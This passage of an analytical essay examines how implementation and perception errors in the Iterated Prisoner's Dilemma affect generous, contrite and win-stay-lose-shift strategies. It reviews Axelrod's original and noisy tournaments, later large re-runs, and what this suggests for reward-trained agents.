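# Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and what it predicts for learned agents

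## The repeated game, errors in play, and two ways to produce a strategy

In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players play many rounds, and in each round they choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, but both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Biologists, economists and philosophers have long used the game as a simple model of cooperation between parties who could gain by cheating.

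In the simplest versions of the game, players always make the move they intend. If moves occasionally go wrong, a strategy that answers every defection with a defection can turn one mistake into a long series of retaliations. The usual lesson is that errors favour players who forgive. This lesson comes from contests between handwritten strategies and from simulated populations in which better-scoring strategies multiply. Many artificial agents instead learn their strategies by training on reward, and it isn't obvious that the lesson applies to them.

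### The game and its payoffs

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997, last revised 2025). Most of what follows needs only two sets of payoffs.

| Your move | Other's move | Name of your payoff | Standard payoffs | Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) |
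|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | Temptation, T | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Reward, R | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | Punishment, P | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Sucker's payoff, S | 0 | −1 |

With the standard payoffs, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

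In the donation game, cooperating means incurring a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, and defecting means doing nothing. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever b > c > 0. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) points out that R + P = T + S in this game, so a player's long-run payoff depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on the timing. The standard payoffs lack this property, and the difference matters once errors enter. When two players take turns exploiting each other, each averages 2.5 under the standard payoffs, a quarter of the way down from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the donation game each averages (b − c)/2, which is halfway down.

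Repetition can favor cooperation because defecting now can lower your payoff later. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, let the game continue after each round with a fixed probability w, so it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Suppose the other player begins by cooperating and then copies your last move. Under the standard payoffs, steady cooperation earns you 3 a round. Steady defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worse when w exceeds 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worse when w exceeds 2/3, meaning games last more than three rounds on average. In the donation game, both thresholds are w = 1/3.

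If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Most models therefore leave the end uncertain or let the game run forever. Even then, repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. If both players always defect, neither has a reason to change, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

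### Strategies and a single mistaken defection

A strategy is a rule that sets a player's move, or the probability of each move, given what has happened so far. A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move. It cooperates with probability p if the other player cooperated and with probability q if the other player defected. A memory-one strategy depends on both players' last moves, so it needs four probabilities. In the usual order, these are the probabilities of cooperating after both cooperated (CC), after only the other player defected (CD), after only the player itself defected (DC), and after both defected (DD).

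Always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1) and always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). Tit for tat (TFT) is (1, 0, 1, 0). It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and it won the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Generous tit for tat (GTFT) is (1, q, 1, q). It does the same, except that it cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also called Pavlov, is (1, 0, 0, 1). It repeats its last move after a high payoff (T or R) and switches after a low one (P or S). Grim is (1, 0, 0, 0) and cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round.

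Contrite tit for tat needs one more piece of information, which Boerlijst and colleagues call standing. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected while in good standing against a player in bad standing. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. The contrite player cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing. It therefore accepts punishment for its own mistaken defections but still punishes those of the other player.

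The table shows how two copies of each strategy play when one defects by accident after both have been cooperating. In each cell, the first letter is the move of the player that made the error, and the second is its partner's move. No further errors occur.

| Strategy of both players | Round of the error | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | D C | C C | C C | C C |
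| Tit for tat | D C | C D | D C | C D |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | D C | C D (chance 2/3), else C C | D C (chance 4/9), else C C | C D (chance 8/27), else C C |
| Contrite tit for tat | D C | C D | C C | C C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D C | D D | C C | C C |
| Grim | D C | D D | D D | D D |

Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another error happens to stop them. The generous pair does the same until one player forgives a defection, which takes two retaliations on average when q is 1/3. The contrite pair returns to cooperation after exactly one retaliation. In the win-stay, lose-shift pair, the player who defected by mistake earns T, so it defects again, while its partner earns S and switches to defection. The low payoff from mutual defection then makes both switch back to cooperation.

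The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Per Molander's formula for the highest safe value of q, which is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). This is 1/3 under the standard payoffs and 2/3 in the donation game. (The entry mistakenly prints 25% for the standard payoffs; Boerlijst and colleagues also use 1/3.) The first term keeps q low enough that a deliberate defection gains nothing. If you defect once against a player with q = 1/3 and then cooperate, you get 5 in the first round and, in the second, 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, for an expected total of 6. Cooperating in both rounds would also give you 6, but if q were any higher, defecting first would give you more.

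Whether win-stay, lose-shift discourages deliberate defection depends on the payoffs. Under the standard payoffs, a player who defects once against this strategy and then follows it earns 5 and then 1, the same total of 6 as two rounds of cooperation. If the game might end early, defecting earns slightly more on average. In the donation game, the defector earns 3 and then 0, where cooperation would have earned 4. A result for this strategy in one game may therefore not hold in the other.

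Everything in the table assumes simultaneous moves. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) examines a version in which the players take turns. In that version, win-stay, lose-shift no longer corrects errors, and neither does tit for tat.

### What kind of error, and when it arrives

The slips in the table are implementation errors, often called trembling-hand errors, in which a player intends one move and makes the other. The noise level ε, or error rate, is the probability that a given player makes such an error in a given round. Both players see the move actually made. In a perception error, the player makes the move it intended, but the other player sees the opposite move.

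The distinction determines whether contrition works. Suppose two contrite players meet, and the first cooperates but the second sees a defection. The second treats this as provocation and defects, counting its own defection as justified. The first has no record of provoking it, so it treats this as an offence and defects in turn. The pair then alternates exactly as two tit for tat players do. Win-stay, lose-shift still recovers, one round later than before, and generous tit for tat recovers as soon as one player leaves a defection unpunished.

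Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, define perception errors slightly differently. In their model, a player means to cooperate but defects, and wrongly believes that it cooperated, while its partner sees the true move. The mistaken player is now the one who moved rather than the one who observed, but the two still disagree about what happened. Contrition doesn't help because the player who defected doesn't know it did.

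*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) also distinguishes a player's intended strategy from the effective strategy that results from implementation errors. If the error rate is ε, a player who intends to cooperate with probability x cooperates with probability (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x). At a 5% error rate, a player who intends tit for tat effectively plays (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05), so it cooperates after one in twenty of its opponent's defections, on average, even though its rule includes no generosity.

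A strategy may face errors while it is being developed, so that the process that shapes it can respond to them, or only afterwards. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, re-ran the surviving programs from that tournament with a 1% error rate. They concede that the test is a little unfair, because many of the programmers would probably have included error correction if the rules had mentioned errors. It also matters whether opponents have adapted to noise. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found generous tit for tat highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat even more effective against players who had.

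### Selection and reward training

Selection is one way to produce strategies without writing them by hand. Players in a population use various rules and play one another, and each rule is then copied into the next generation in proportion to its score. Rules that score above the population average become more common and the others dwindle, while mutation occasionally introduces a new rule. Selection changes only the share of players using each rule. A tit-for-tat player doesn't become more generous, but generous players may come to outnumber tit-for-tat players.

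In reward training, a single agent plays, receives payoffs, and adjusts its own behaviour to earn more. In gradient ascent, the mathematically cleanest version, the agent's strategy is a set of numbers such as p and q, and each step changes them slightly in the direction that most increases its expected payoff. The agent does not copy other agents. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) calls this a "fundamental difference" from models in which players imitate fitter individuals.

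A mutant with q = 1/3 can appear in a population of tit-for-tat players and spread if it scores well, even if no rule with q between 0 and 1/3 ever appears. A gradient learner that starts at q = 0 has to reach 1/3 through small changes, and it will start moving toward 1/3 only if the first small increase in q raises its score.

It is debatable how deeply the two processes differ, because their mathematics partly overlaps. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) describes a simple reward learner, called cross learning, which picks an action at random according to its current probabilities and updates them based on the reward. As its steps become very small, its path converges to that of the standard equation of selection. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces this theorem to Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin in 1997. LaPorte and colleagues model an evolving population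 in which every mutant is very close to the prevailing rule, and that population moves up a payoff gradient much as a learner would. Neither result makes the two processes equivalent in general, because the theorem covers only an agent choosing from a fixed list of actions with no memory of earlier rounds, and the population model allows only tiny mutations.

How a strategy changes is also separate from whom it plays. People tend to associate selection with a large population and reward training with self-play, in which an agent's opponent is a copy of itself or another agent learning by the same method, but neither pairing is necessary. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* pits a learner against an opponent that never changes. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), each member of a population plays every other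 member and itself, and then all of them take a gradient step at once. If gradient learners in a pair behave differently from players under selection in a population, the cause could be either the gradient updates or the population.

### Generosity is not the cooperation rate

Generosity here means the probability, set by a player's rule, that the player cooperates after the other player has defected. The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a player cooperates, and it depends on the opponents as much as on the rule. For example, a generous tit-for-tat player with a generosity of q = 1/3 cooperates in every round against an unconditional cooperator and in about a third of rounds against an unconditional defector.

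In the noisy re-run by Knight and colleagues, players cooperated in 65% of rounds on average, the winner in 61%, and tit for tat in 70%. These rates don't measure generosity, because a player can forgive occasional slips by cooperative partners and defect steadily against everyone else. Tit for tat cooperated more often than the winner even though its intended generosity is zero, the lowest possible. The same paper can therefore report that cooperating slightly less than average goes with success under noise and still repeat the advice to be generous in noisy settings. Measuring generosity requires looking at the rule, or at what the player does after a defection.

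Generosity needs careful treatment even in memory-one strategies, because it may depend on the player's own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift always defects after the opponent alone defects, and always cooperates after mutual defection. Contrite tit for tat also punishes every unprovoked defection. Both strategies recover from implementation errors without being generous to a player who defects unprovoked. If either does well under noise, that supports the claim that noise favours strategies that repair errors, which is weaker than the claim that it favours generosity.

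### The argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the predominant view that unavoidable errors call for more forgiveness. To get from there to a prediction about trained agents takes an argument with three premises:

1. Noise favours forgiving strategies.
2. It does so because of the game itself, and not because of the method that selects the strategies.
3. Reward training responds to that feature of the game.

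It would follow that agents trained on reward in a noisy game tend to become forgiving.

The Encyclopedia restricts the premise that noise favours forgiveness to low error rates, because at an error rate of one half the other player's moves are random and the best reply is to defect every time. Even at low error rates, whether the premise holds may depend on which opponents are present.

Two tit-for-tat players lose payoff to their feud whether they were programmed, evolved or trained, which supports the claim that the game is responsible. But a loss to both players need not reward either one for changing alone. Selection may also remove generosity after producing it. Boyd and Mathew note that unconditional cooperators can invade a population of generous players, and that defectors can then invade the cooperators. If generosity fares this way, the process that produces a strategy matters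 as well as the payoffs.

In reward training, an agent learns from its own payoffs, and feuds in a noisy game lower its reward. Whether its next small adjustment makes it more forgiving may still depend on its current rule and on what its opponent is learning at the same time. Tournaments, evolving populations and several kinds of trained agent test the three premises.

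## The first noisy tournaments and why tit for tat fails in them

Tit for tat owes its fame to two computer tournaments played without errors. Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose its moves at random. Every match in the first tournament lasted exactly 200 moves, according to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second drew 63, and tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won both. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) calls this remarkable because the second tournament's entrants knew who had won the first and were trying to do better.

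*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) summarises Axelrod's explanation: tit for tat never defects first, punishes defection at once, ignores everything before the last move, and is easy for other players to understand. Axelrod counted its short memory as forgiveness, but this forgiveness is limited, since tit for tat resumes cooperating only after the other player does.

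Axelrod (1997) recalls in *The Complexity of Cooperation* that he tried to allow for errors at the time by telling entrants that one of the programs would play at random. He later realised that this missed the problem, because a random program only adds one more bad partner, whereas errors can spoil a match between two programs that would otherwise have cooperated throughout.

### Why rarer errors don't help in the long run

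The damage is easy to calculate for two players who use the same reactive strategy. Let p′ and q′ be the probabilities that a player actually cooperates after the other's cooperation and after its defection, once errors are included. Let s be the share of rounds in which each player cooperates in the long run. A player's partner cooperated in the previous round with probability s and defected with probability 1 − s, so

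s = p′s + q′(1 − s), which gives s = q′ / (1 − (p′ − q′)).

For tit for tat, q′ is ε and p′ is 1 − ε, so the formula gives ε/(2ε), which means it cooperates in half of rounds whatever the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, generous tit for tat with q = 1/3 has q′ = 0.35 and p′ = 0.95, so it cooperates in 0.35/0.40 = 87.5% of rounds.

The error rate drops out because rarer errors start fewer feuds between tit-for-tat players but also make each feud last longer. Only another error can end a feud.

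To calculate payoffs from cooperation rates, we need to know how often the two players' moves coincide. Your move this round depends on my last move, which depended on your move before that. My move this round belongs to a separate chain, which runs through your last move. An error in one chain never reaches the other, so the players' moves in any round are independent. Two tit-for-tat players therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes, and under the standard payoffs each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Imhof and colleagues give the general formula, (R + S + T + P)/4. Two players tossing coins would do equally well, a result that Wu and Axelrod credit to Per Molander in 1985. The generous pair averages 2.86 points.

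These are averages for a very long game, and a tournament match may end well before they apply. Two tit-for-tat players start out cooperating, and each cooperates in round t with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t. In a match of 151 rounds, they average about 2.52 points a round with a 1% error rate. With a 0.1% error rate they average about 2.93, which is only a small loss. So an arbitrarily small amount of noise ruins tit for tat only if the game lasts long enough for errors to accumulate.

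### What generosity earns against different partners

Two generous players do better together than two strict ones, but a tournament entrant chooses only its own rule and may not score higher by being generous. The next table therefore gives each rule's long-run score per round against four partners, under the standard payoffs and with all players making errors 5% of the time.

| Player | Against tit for tat | Against generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
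|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 2.86 | 3.04 | 1.10 |
| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | 2.69 | 2.86 | 3.01 | 0.80 |

Generosity gains 0.44 points a round against a strict tit-for-tat player, even though that partner does nothing to help end the feud. It loses 0.30 points a round against an unconditional defector and makes almost no difference against the other two partners. In a field of these four types, generosity therefore raises a player's average score if there are more than about two tit-for-tat players for every three unconditional defectors.

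The game and the error rate are the same in every column, but the sign of the difference still depends on the partner. So when generosity succeeds in a tournament, the result reflects which strategies entered as well as the noise.

### Cooperating more than one's partner

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a tournament to find strategies that do well under noise. In *When in Doubt*, they report that tit for tat did rather poorly, in sharp contrast to its performance in Axelrod's tournaments, and that the effective strategies were generally generous. One of the strategies that entered the literature through this tournament was Nice and Forgiving.

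By "generous" they meant that a strategy cooperated more than its partners did. This describes how matches turned out, whereas a player's generosity q is part of its rule. A player with a positive q is often generous in the tournament's sense too. At a 5% error rate, generous tit for tat cooperates in 83% of rounds against tit for tat, which cooperates in 79%. But against an unconditional cooperator, generous tit for tat cooperates in 92% of rounds and its partner in 95%, so it isn't generous by the tournament's definition. It also can't be generous, on average, against a copy of itself, since both copies follow the same rule. Strict tit for tat does count as generous against an unconditional defector, because it sometimes copies the defector's accidental cooperation and so cooperates more often than the defector does.

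Surprisingly, the definition implies that the effective strategies in this tournament tended to score less than their own partners. Two players' scores in a round differ only when one cooperates and the other defects, and then the cooperator gets T − S less. A player who cooperates more often than its partner over a whole match must therefore score less than its partner. In the match just described, generous tit for tat earns 2.69 points a round and tit for tat earns 2.86. Such strategies could still do well overall because a tournament adds up points across matches and gives no credit for outscoring a partner. Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments although it can never outscore its partner in a match.

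Strategies differ in many ways at once, so the finding about which ones succeeded doesn't show that making a given strategy more generous would have raised its score. An experiment by Van Lange and colleagues comes closer to isolating generosity. Participants decided in each round how many coins to give a partner whose responses the experimenters had programmed. One kind of partner gave back exactly as many coins as it had received in the previous round, and the other gave one more. Noise sometimes made a player give less than intended. It reduced participants' cooperation with the strictly reciprocal partner. The partner that added a coin overcame this effect and drew more cooperation under noise than the strict partner did.

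Only the partner's generosity varied here, so it is fairly clear that generosity caused the difference. But the outcome was how much people cooperated with the generous partner, not how much that partner earned.

### Generosity against contrition in Axelrod's second field

Axelrod returned to the subject after Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a simulation in 1993 in which win-stay, lose-shift outperformed tit for tat under noise. He writes in *The Complexity of Cooperation* that the article made him feel "a little protective" of tit for tat, and curious how the new strategy would do against a more varied field. He and the game theorist Jianzhong Wu got the 63 programs from his second tournament running again and gave each intended move a 1% chance of going wrong. Matches averaged 151 moves, and Axelrod and Wu averaged the scores over twenty runs of the tournament.

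Wu and Axelrod tested four new rules. Generous tit for tat cooperated 10% of the time when it would otherwise have defected, well below the one third used above. Contrite tit for tat, as before, accepted retaliation for its own accidental defections but punished the other player's. The other two rules were win-stay, lose-shift and a version of it with the same 10% generosity.

| Rule | How many of the 63 original programs scored higher | What happened to it in the ecological simulation |
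|---|---|---|
| Generous tit for tat | 0 | Early success, then decline |
| Contrite tit for tat | 5 | 97% of the population after 2,000 generations |
| Generous win-stay, lose-shift | 48 | Below one in a million by generation 100 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 55 | Below one in a million by generation 100 |

Wu and Axelrod ran a tournament of 67 rules and varied the error rate from 0.1% to 10%. Generous and contrite tit for tat did well throughout, with the generous version slightly ahead at low error rates and the contrite one above 1%.

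A match against ordinary tit for tat shows why the two strategies should be so close. If the contrite player slips, it accepts one retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the tit-for-tat player slips, contrition doesn't help, because the contrite player did nothing wrong. It retaliates, and the feud lasts until another error, which takes about 50 rounds on average when each player errs 1% of the time. The generous player can end a feud no matter who started it, but it can forgive only every other round and does so one time in ten, so it needs about 20 rounds. Generosity has the advantage at very low error rates, because waiting for another error can take the rest of the match. At high error rates, the next error comes soon, and the contrite player still recovers from its own slips immediately.

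The last column of the table comes from what Axelrod calls an ecological simulation, which has selection but no mutation. All 67 rules start with equal shares of the population, and no new rules appear. As the rules that cope badly with noise die out, the survivors increasingly meet opponents that cope well. The rule that came eighth in the original tournament did well for a few hundred generations and then declined. Contrite tit for tat led by generation 1,000 and made up nearly all of the population by generation 2,000.

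Much of this follows from how well each rule does against its own copies, which it meets more often as it spreads. With a 1% error rate and long matches, two contrite players average about 2.98 points a round, while two players with 10% generosity average about 2.91 because their feuds last longer. Contrition also gives no advantage to a player who defects on purpose.

Wu and Axelrod therefore conclude that generosity is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise, because a player then has to correct their errors for them. If the others have adapted, a player need only correct its own errors, and contrition does that faster than generosity and without the risk of exploitation.

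I think it is fair to read the first half of that conclusion as better supported than the second.

The adapted population in this simulation consisted almost entirely of contrite players, so contrition's success came mainly against other contrite players. Wu and Axelrod also tried only one level of generosity. Generous players with q = 1/3 would average about 2.97 points with each other, nearly as much as contrite players do, and might not have declined so quickly once the exploiters were gone.

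Whether contrition works also depends on the kind of error. In this tournament a player knew when its own move had gone wrong. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, Herrera and Kydd (2023) consider players who disagree about who started a conflict. They argue that to escape the cycle of punishment, a player must be generous enough to resume cooperation even if it is convinced that the other side started the conflict and has not apologised.

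### Why win-stay, lose-shift did so badly

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from errors when it plays itself. By Imhof and colleagues' formulas, two such players earn about 2.95 points a round at a 1% error rate, more than Wu and Axelrod's generous pair. But an unconditional defector can exploit win-stay, lose-shift every second round, because win-stay, lose-shift tries cooperating after mutual defection. By the same formulas, win-stay, lose-shift then earns about 0.54 points a round, while the defector earns about 2.985, slightly more than a second win-stay, lose-shift player would.

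Wu and Axelrod attribute the poor result of win-stay, lose-shift to this weakness and conclude that the strategy is "not robust". But the standard payoffs put it at an unusual disadvantage, because players lose nothing by defecting against it, whereas they would in the donation game. The tournament is good evidence that the strategy does badly against these entrants with these payoffs, but weaker evidence about how it does in general.

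### Were the fields too narrow?

One objection to both tournaments is that somebody chose the entrants. The 63 programs in Wu and Axelrod's field came from people who knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and had no reason to prepare for errors. Wu and Axelrod then added the four rules they wanted to compare. Van Lange and colleagues point out that simulation results depend on the strategies included, which tend to be variants of reciprocity. They add that if real people are more exploitative than these strategies, generosity could elicit less cooperation than strict tit for tat. The payoffs calculated above support this, since generosity gains most against strict reciprocators and loses against unconditional defectors.

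At a conference in 1988, Axelrod asked an American and a Soviet security specialist, Catherine Kelleher and Sergei Blagovolin, to play a noisy game in front of the audience. Each move had a one-in-six chance of going wrong, and neither player could tell whether the other's moves were intended. Kelleher defected in six of the nine rounds and Blagovolin in four. Blagovolin thought most of her defections were errors. Kelleher explained afterwards that she had expected him to think so and had defected on purpose. She scored 25 points to his 15. Axelrod calculates in *The Complexity of Cooperation* that with the same errors, two contrite tit-for-tat players would have scored 27 and 22, so even Kelleher would have gained from handling mistakes better.

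Wu and Axelrod have some replies to the objection. Many people with different ideas about how to win wrote the 63 programs, and none of them wrote a program to make generosity look good. Generous and contrite tit for tat did well across a hundredfold range of error rates. The ecological simulation drastically changed the mix of opponents, and a modified tit for tat still won, although the winner changed from the generous version to the contrite one. Axelrod also made the programs available, and his documentation, *TourExec-Doc* (Axelrod, 1996), describes an adjustable noise level, so anyone who doubted the result could run the programs again.

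These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that another field would give the same answer. Bendor came to see this reliance on particular fields as a shortcoming of the literature. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bendor, 1993) notes that earlier work had examined only specific strategies, either analytically or in particular tournaments, and sets out to treat the problem more generally. It finds that when players can't observe each other's behaviour reliably, there is a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. On this view, generosity always makes a strategy easier to exploit, and whether it is still worthwhile depends on the field.

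Another way around the objection is to let human players supply the strategies, so that nobody picks the field to suit a theory. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which intended moves sometimes went wrong. The participants used a wide variety of strategies. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, but only where the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that players could sustain it without anyone gaining by deviating alone. The successful strategies in those games were lenient, in that they didn't retaliate for a first defection, and many also tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

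## Large tournaments re-run with errors in 2024 and 2025

Volunteers have coded more than 200 strategies in Axelrod-Python, an open-source library, so researchers can now test whether noise still favours forgiveness when hundreds of different strategies play one another. Two large studies, published in 2024 and 2025, have done this. They share three authors and use the same library, so they aren't independent of each other.

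### The 1980 programs with a 1% error rate

Knight and colleagues began with the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament. They made as few changes as possible to get the surviving Fortran code running on modern computers, so they didn't have to reinterpret the programs. When they ran the tournament 25,000 times without errors, tit for tat again won most often, in 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. With different random numbers, Axelrod might well have announced a different winner in 1980.

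They then gave each move a 1% chance of going wrong. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped to 28th. The new winner, a program with the file name K65R, had come 47th in 1980. K65R cooperated slightly less than average, while tit for tat cooperated slightly more. Axelrod-Python's *overview of strategies* credits K65R to Mark F. Batell but doesn't describe its rule, and lists it among the programs that nobody has rewritten for the library.

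Borufsen's program is better documented. It normally plays much like tit for tat, but it has rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks how often its opponent has cooperated, and if the opponent seems random or hostile, it stops forgiving and switches to defection. It finished in the top ten under noise, well ahead of tit for tat.

Among all the players, those that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better. Bendor and colleagues found the opposite in 1991. We can't tell from either result how readily the successful players forgave a defection.

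As Knight and colleagues concede, the 1980 entrants weren't designing for errors. This ranking therefore shows which programs happened to cope with noise, not which strategies the same people would have written for a noisy game.

### How this fits the 1995 result

In Wu and Axelrod's tournament, generous tit for tat had outscored all 63 of these programs with the same error rate and average match length. The code may even be the same, since Axelrod's surviving program is filed under the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems' *Coping With Noise* (1996). In 2025, however, the winning program cooperated less than average.

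The two results are compatible because Knight and colleagues added no generous or contrite rule to this noisy tournament, and Batell's program was the best only among the 63 originals.

Together, the two studies come close to a controlled test of generosity. With errors, strict tit for tat came 28th, while the same rule with 10% generosity came first. Without errors, generosity seems to add very little to a strategy's score against opponents like these. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a smaller 2012 tournament to the original field, generous tit for tat with q = 1/3 averaged 2.819 points a round and strict tit for tat 2.812. The premise that noise favours forgiving strategies is therefore well supported in Axelrod's field.

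The comparison also casts doubt on Knight and colleagues' conclusion from their noisy run that cooperating slightly less than average is a good predictor of success. Tit for tat cooperated in 70% of rounds, above the average of 65%, and generous tit for tat should cooperate about as often or more. If generous tit for tat still beats a program that cooperates in 61% of rounds, a program can win without cooperating less than average, even though the best program available did.

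### Adding two hundred more strategies

Knight and colleagues next combined the original strategies with 209 from the library, making 272 in total, and ran the tournament with error rates of 1% and 5%. The table shows the results for five of the 1980 programs.

| Program and author | Place in 1980 (of 63) | Place with 1% errors (of 272) | Place with 5% errors (of 272) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat (Anatol Rapoport) | 1 | 70 | 69 |
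| Champion (Danny Champion) | 2 | 126 | 156 |
| Tit for two tats (John Maynard Smith) | 24 | 104 | 71 |
| K80R (Robyn Dawes and Mark Batell) | 36 | 10 | 3 |
| K65R (Mark Batell) | 47 | 5 | 18 |

Batell's two programs were each the best of the 1980 entries at one of the two error rates. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more sophisticated entries were too complicated for the cooperative field of 1980 and did better when they faced errors and more complex opponents.

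Champion and tit for two tats are more relevant to forgiveness. Champion cooperates for the first ten moves, then plays tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that, it never punishes a player that has cooperated at least 60% of the time. This tolerance should prevent feuds, but it also lets an opponent defect up to 40% of the time without being punished. Champion finished around the middle of the field with 1% errors and lower with 5%.

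Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single accidental defection doesn't trigger retaliation. It still finished behind tit for tat at both error rates, though the gap shrank from 34 places at the lower rate to two at the higher one.

The difference from the 1995 result probably comes from the opponents. The library includes strategies that repeat a fixed cycle of moves whatever the other player does, and forgiving them gains nothing. It also includes strategies built or trained to find weaknesses. In the error-free version of the 272-strategy tournament, the top players cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit the weaker ones. Against such a field, a forgiving player has fewer chances to restore mutual cooperation and meets more opponents that exploit its forgiveness.

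*Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) tested this more directly by playing selected strategies against 239 from the library, at error rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Generous and contrite tit for tat, which had both done well in 1995, were not competitive with the best strategies.

Hutter also built a tit for tat that is more careful about what it forgives. Suppose it has cooperated n times and the opponent has answered d of those moves with a defection. If the opponent always means to return cooperation, errors alone should produce about εn defections. The strategy calculates

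z = (d − εn) / √(ε(1 − ε)n),

with the denominator never allowed to fall below 1. Once n is at least 5, it always cooperates as long as z is below 2, and otherwise plays ordinary tit for tat. At an error rate of 5%, it tolerates up to nine defections in answer to 100 cooperative moves, when accidents alone would produce about five. An opponent can still defect on purpose now and then, but the share of defections it can get away with beyond the error rate shrinks towards zero as the match goes on.

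This rule outperformed both generous and contrite tit for tat, especially when errors were frequent, but it too fell short of the leaders. Hutter then combined it with a second routine, which estimates the opponent's four memory-one probabilities and calculates the most profitable reply. The combined strategy starts out forgiving and switches to this reply only when the expected gain is large enough. It beat every earlier strategy at all four error rates. At low error rates it also clearly beat the second routine alone because it was better at keeping cooperation going, so forgiveness still helped in this large field.

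### How the range of error rates changes the winner

Any single field of strategies can be unrepresentative, so in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper drew fields at random from 195 library strategies. Each of about 11,400 trials used between 3 and 195 strategies, with matches of up to 200 rounds. They ran every trial in four versions, with or without errors and with a fixed or random ending, for a total of about 45,600 tournaments.

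They also drew the error rate at random between 0 and 1. That choice strongly affected the first analysis of the data, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020). The next table shows which strategies led the noisy tournaments with a fixed number of rounds, depending on which error rates the analysis includes. Each number is a strategy's median placing over all the tournaments it entered, where 0 is first and 1 is last.

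| Error rates included | Number of tournaments | Leading strategies, with median placing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | About 11,400 | Grumpy (0.140), e (0.194), tit for two tats (0.206) |
| Below 0.5 | 5,661 | MEM2 (0.061), Spiteful Tit For Tat (0.063), Nice Meta Winner (0.066) |
| Up to 0.1 | About 1,150 | DBS (0.000), two strategies trained with noise (0.008 and 0.013) |

No strategy appears in more than one row. Glynatsi and Knight found that the leading strategies in the first row ranked high because of tournaments with error rates above 0.5, and did poorly at lower rates. Tit for two tats' third place in that row is therefore weak evidence that forgiveness succeeds.

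When the error rate is above one half, players make the opposite of the move their strategy calls for more often than not. Tit for two tats calls for cooperation unless the opponent has just defected twice in a row, so at an error rate of 0.9 it defects nine times out of ten when the rule calls for cooperation. At error rates above one half, strategies with more lenient rules therefore defect more often.

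Even the second row includes error rates, such as 0.4, at which reciprocity barely works because an opponent's last move is weak evidence of what it intended. Always defect came 15th in that range, and Grudger, which never forgives a defection, came fourth.

The third row, from the 2024 analysis, is the one relevant to occasional mistakes. DBS, a strategy designed for noisy games, has a median placing of 0, which means it won at least half of the tournaments it entered. Glynatsi and colleagues take this to mean that it won all of them, but the median doesn't show that. The strategies in fourth and fifth place knew how long each match would last and defected in the last two rounds, so we can learn little about noise from their success.

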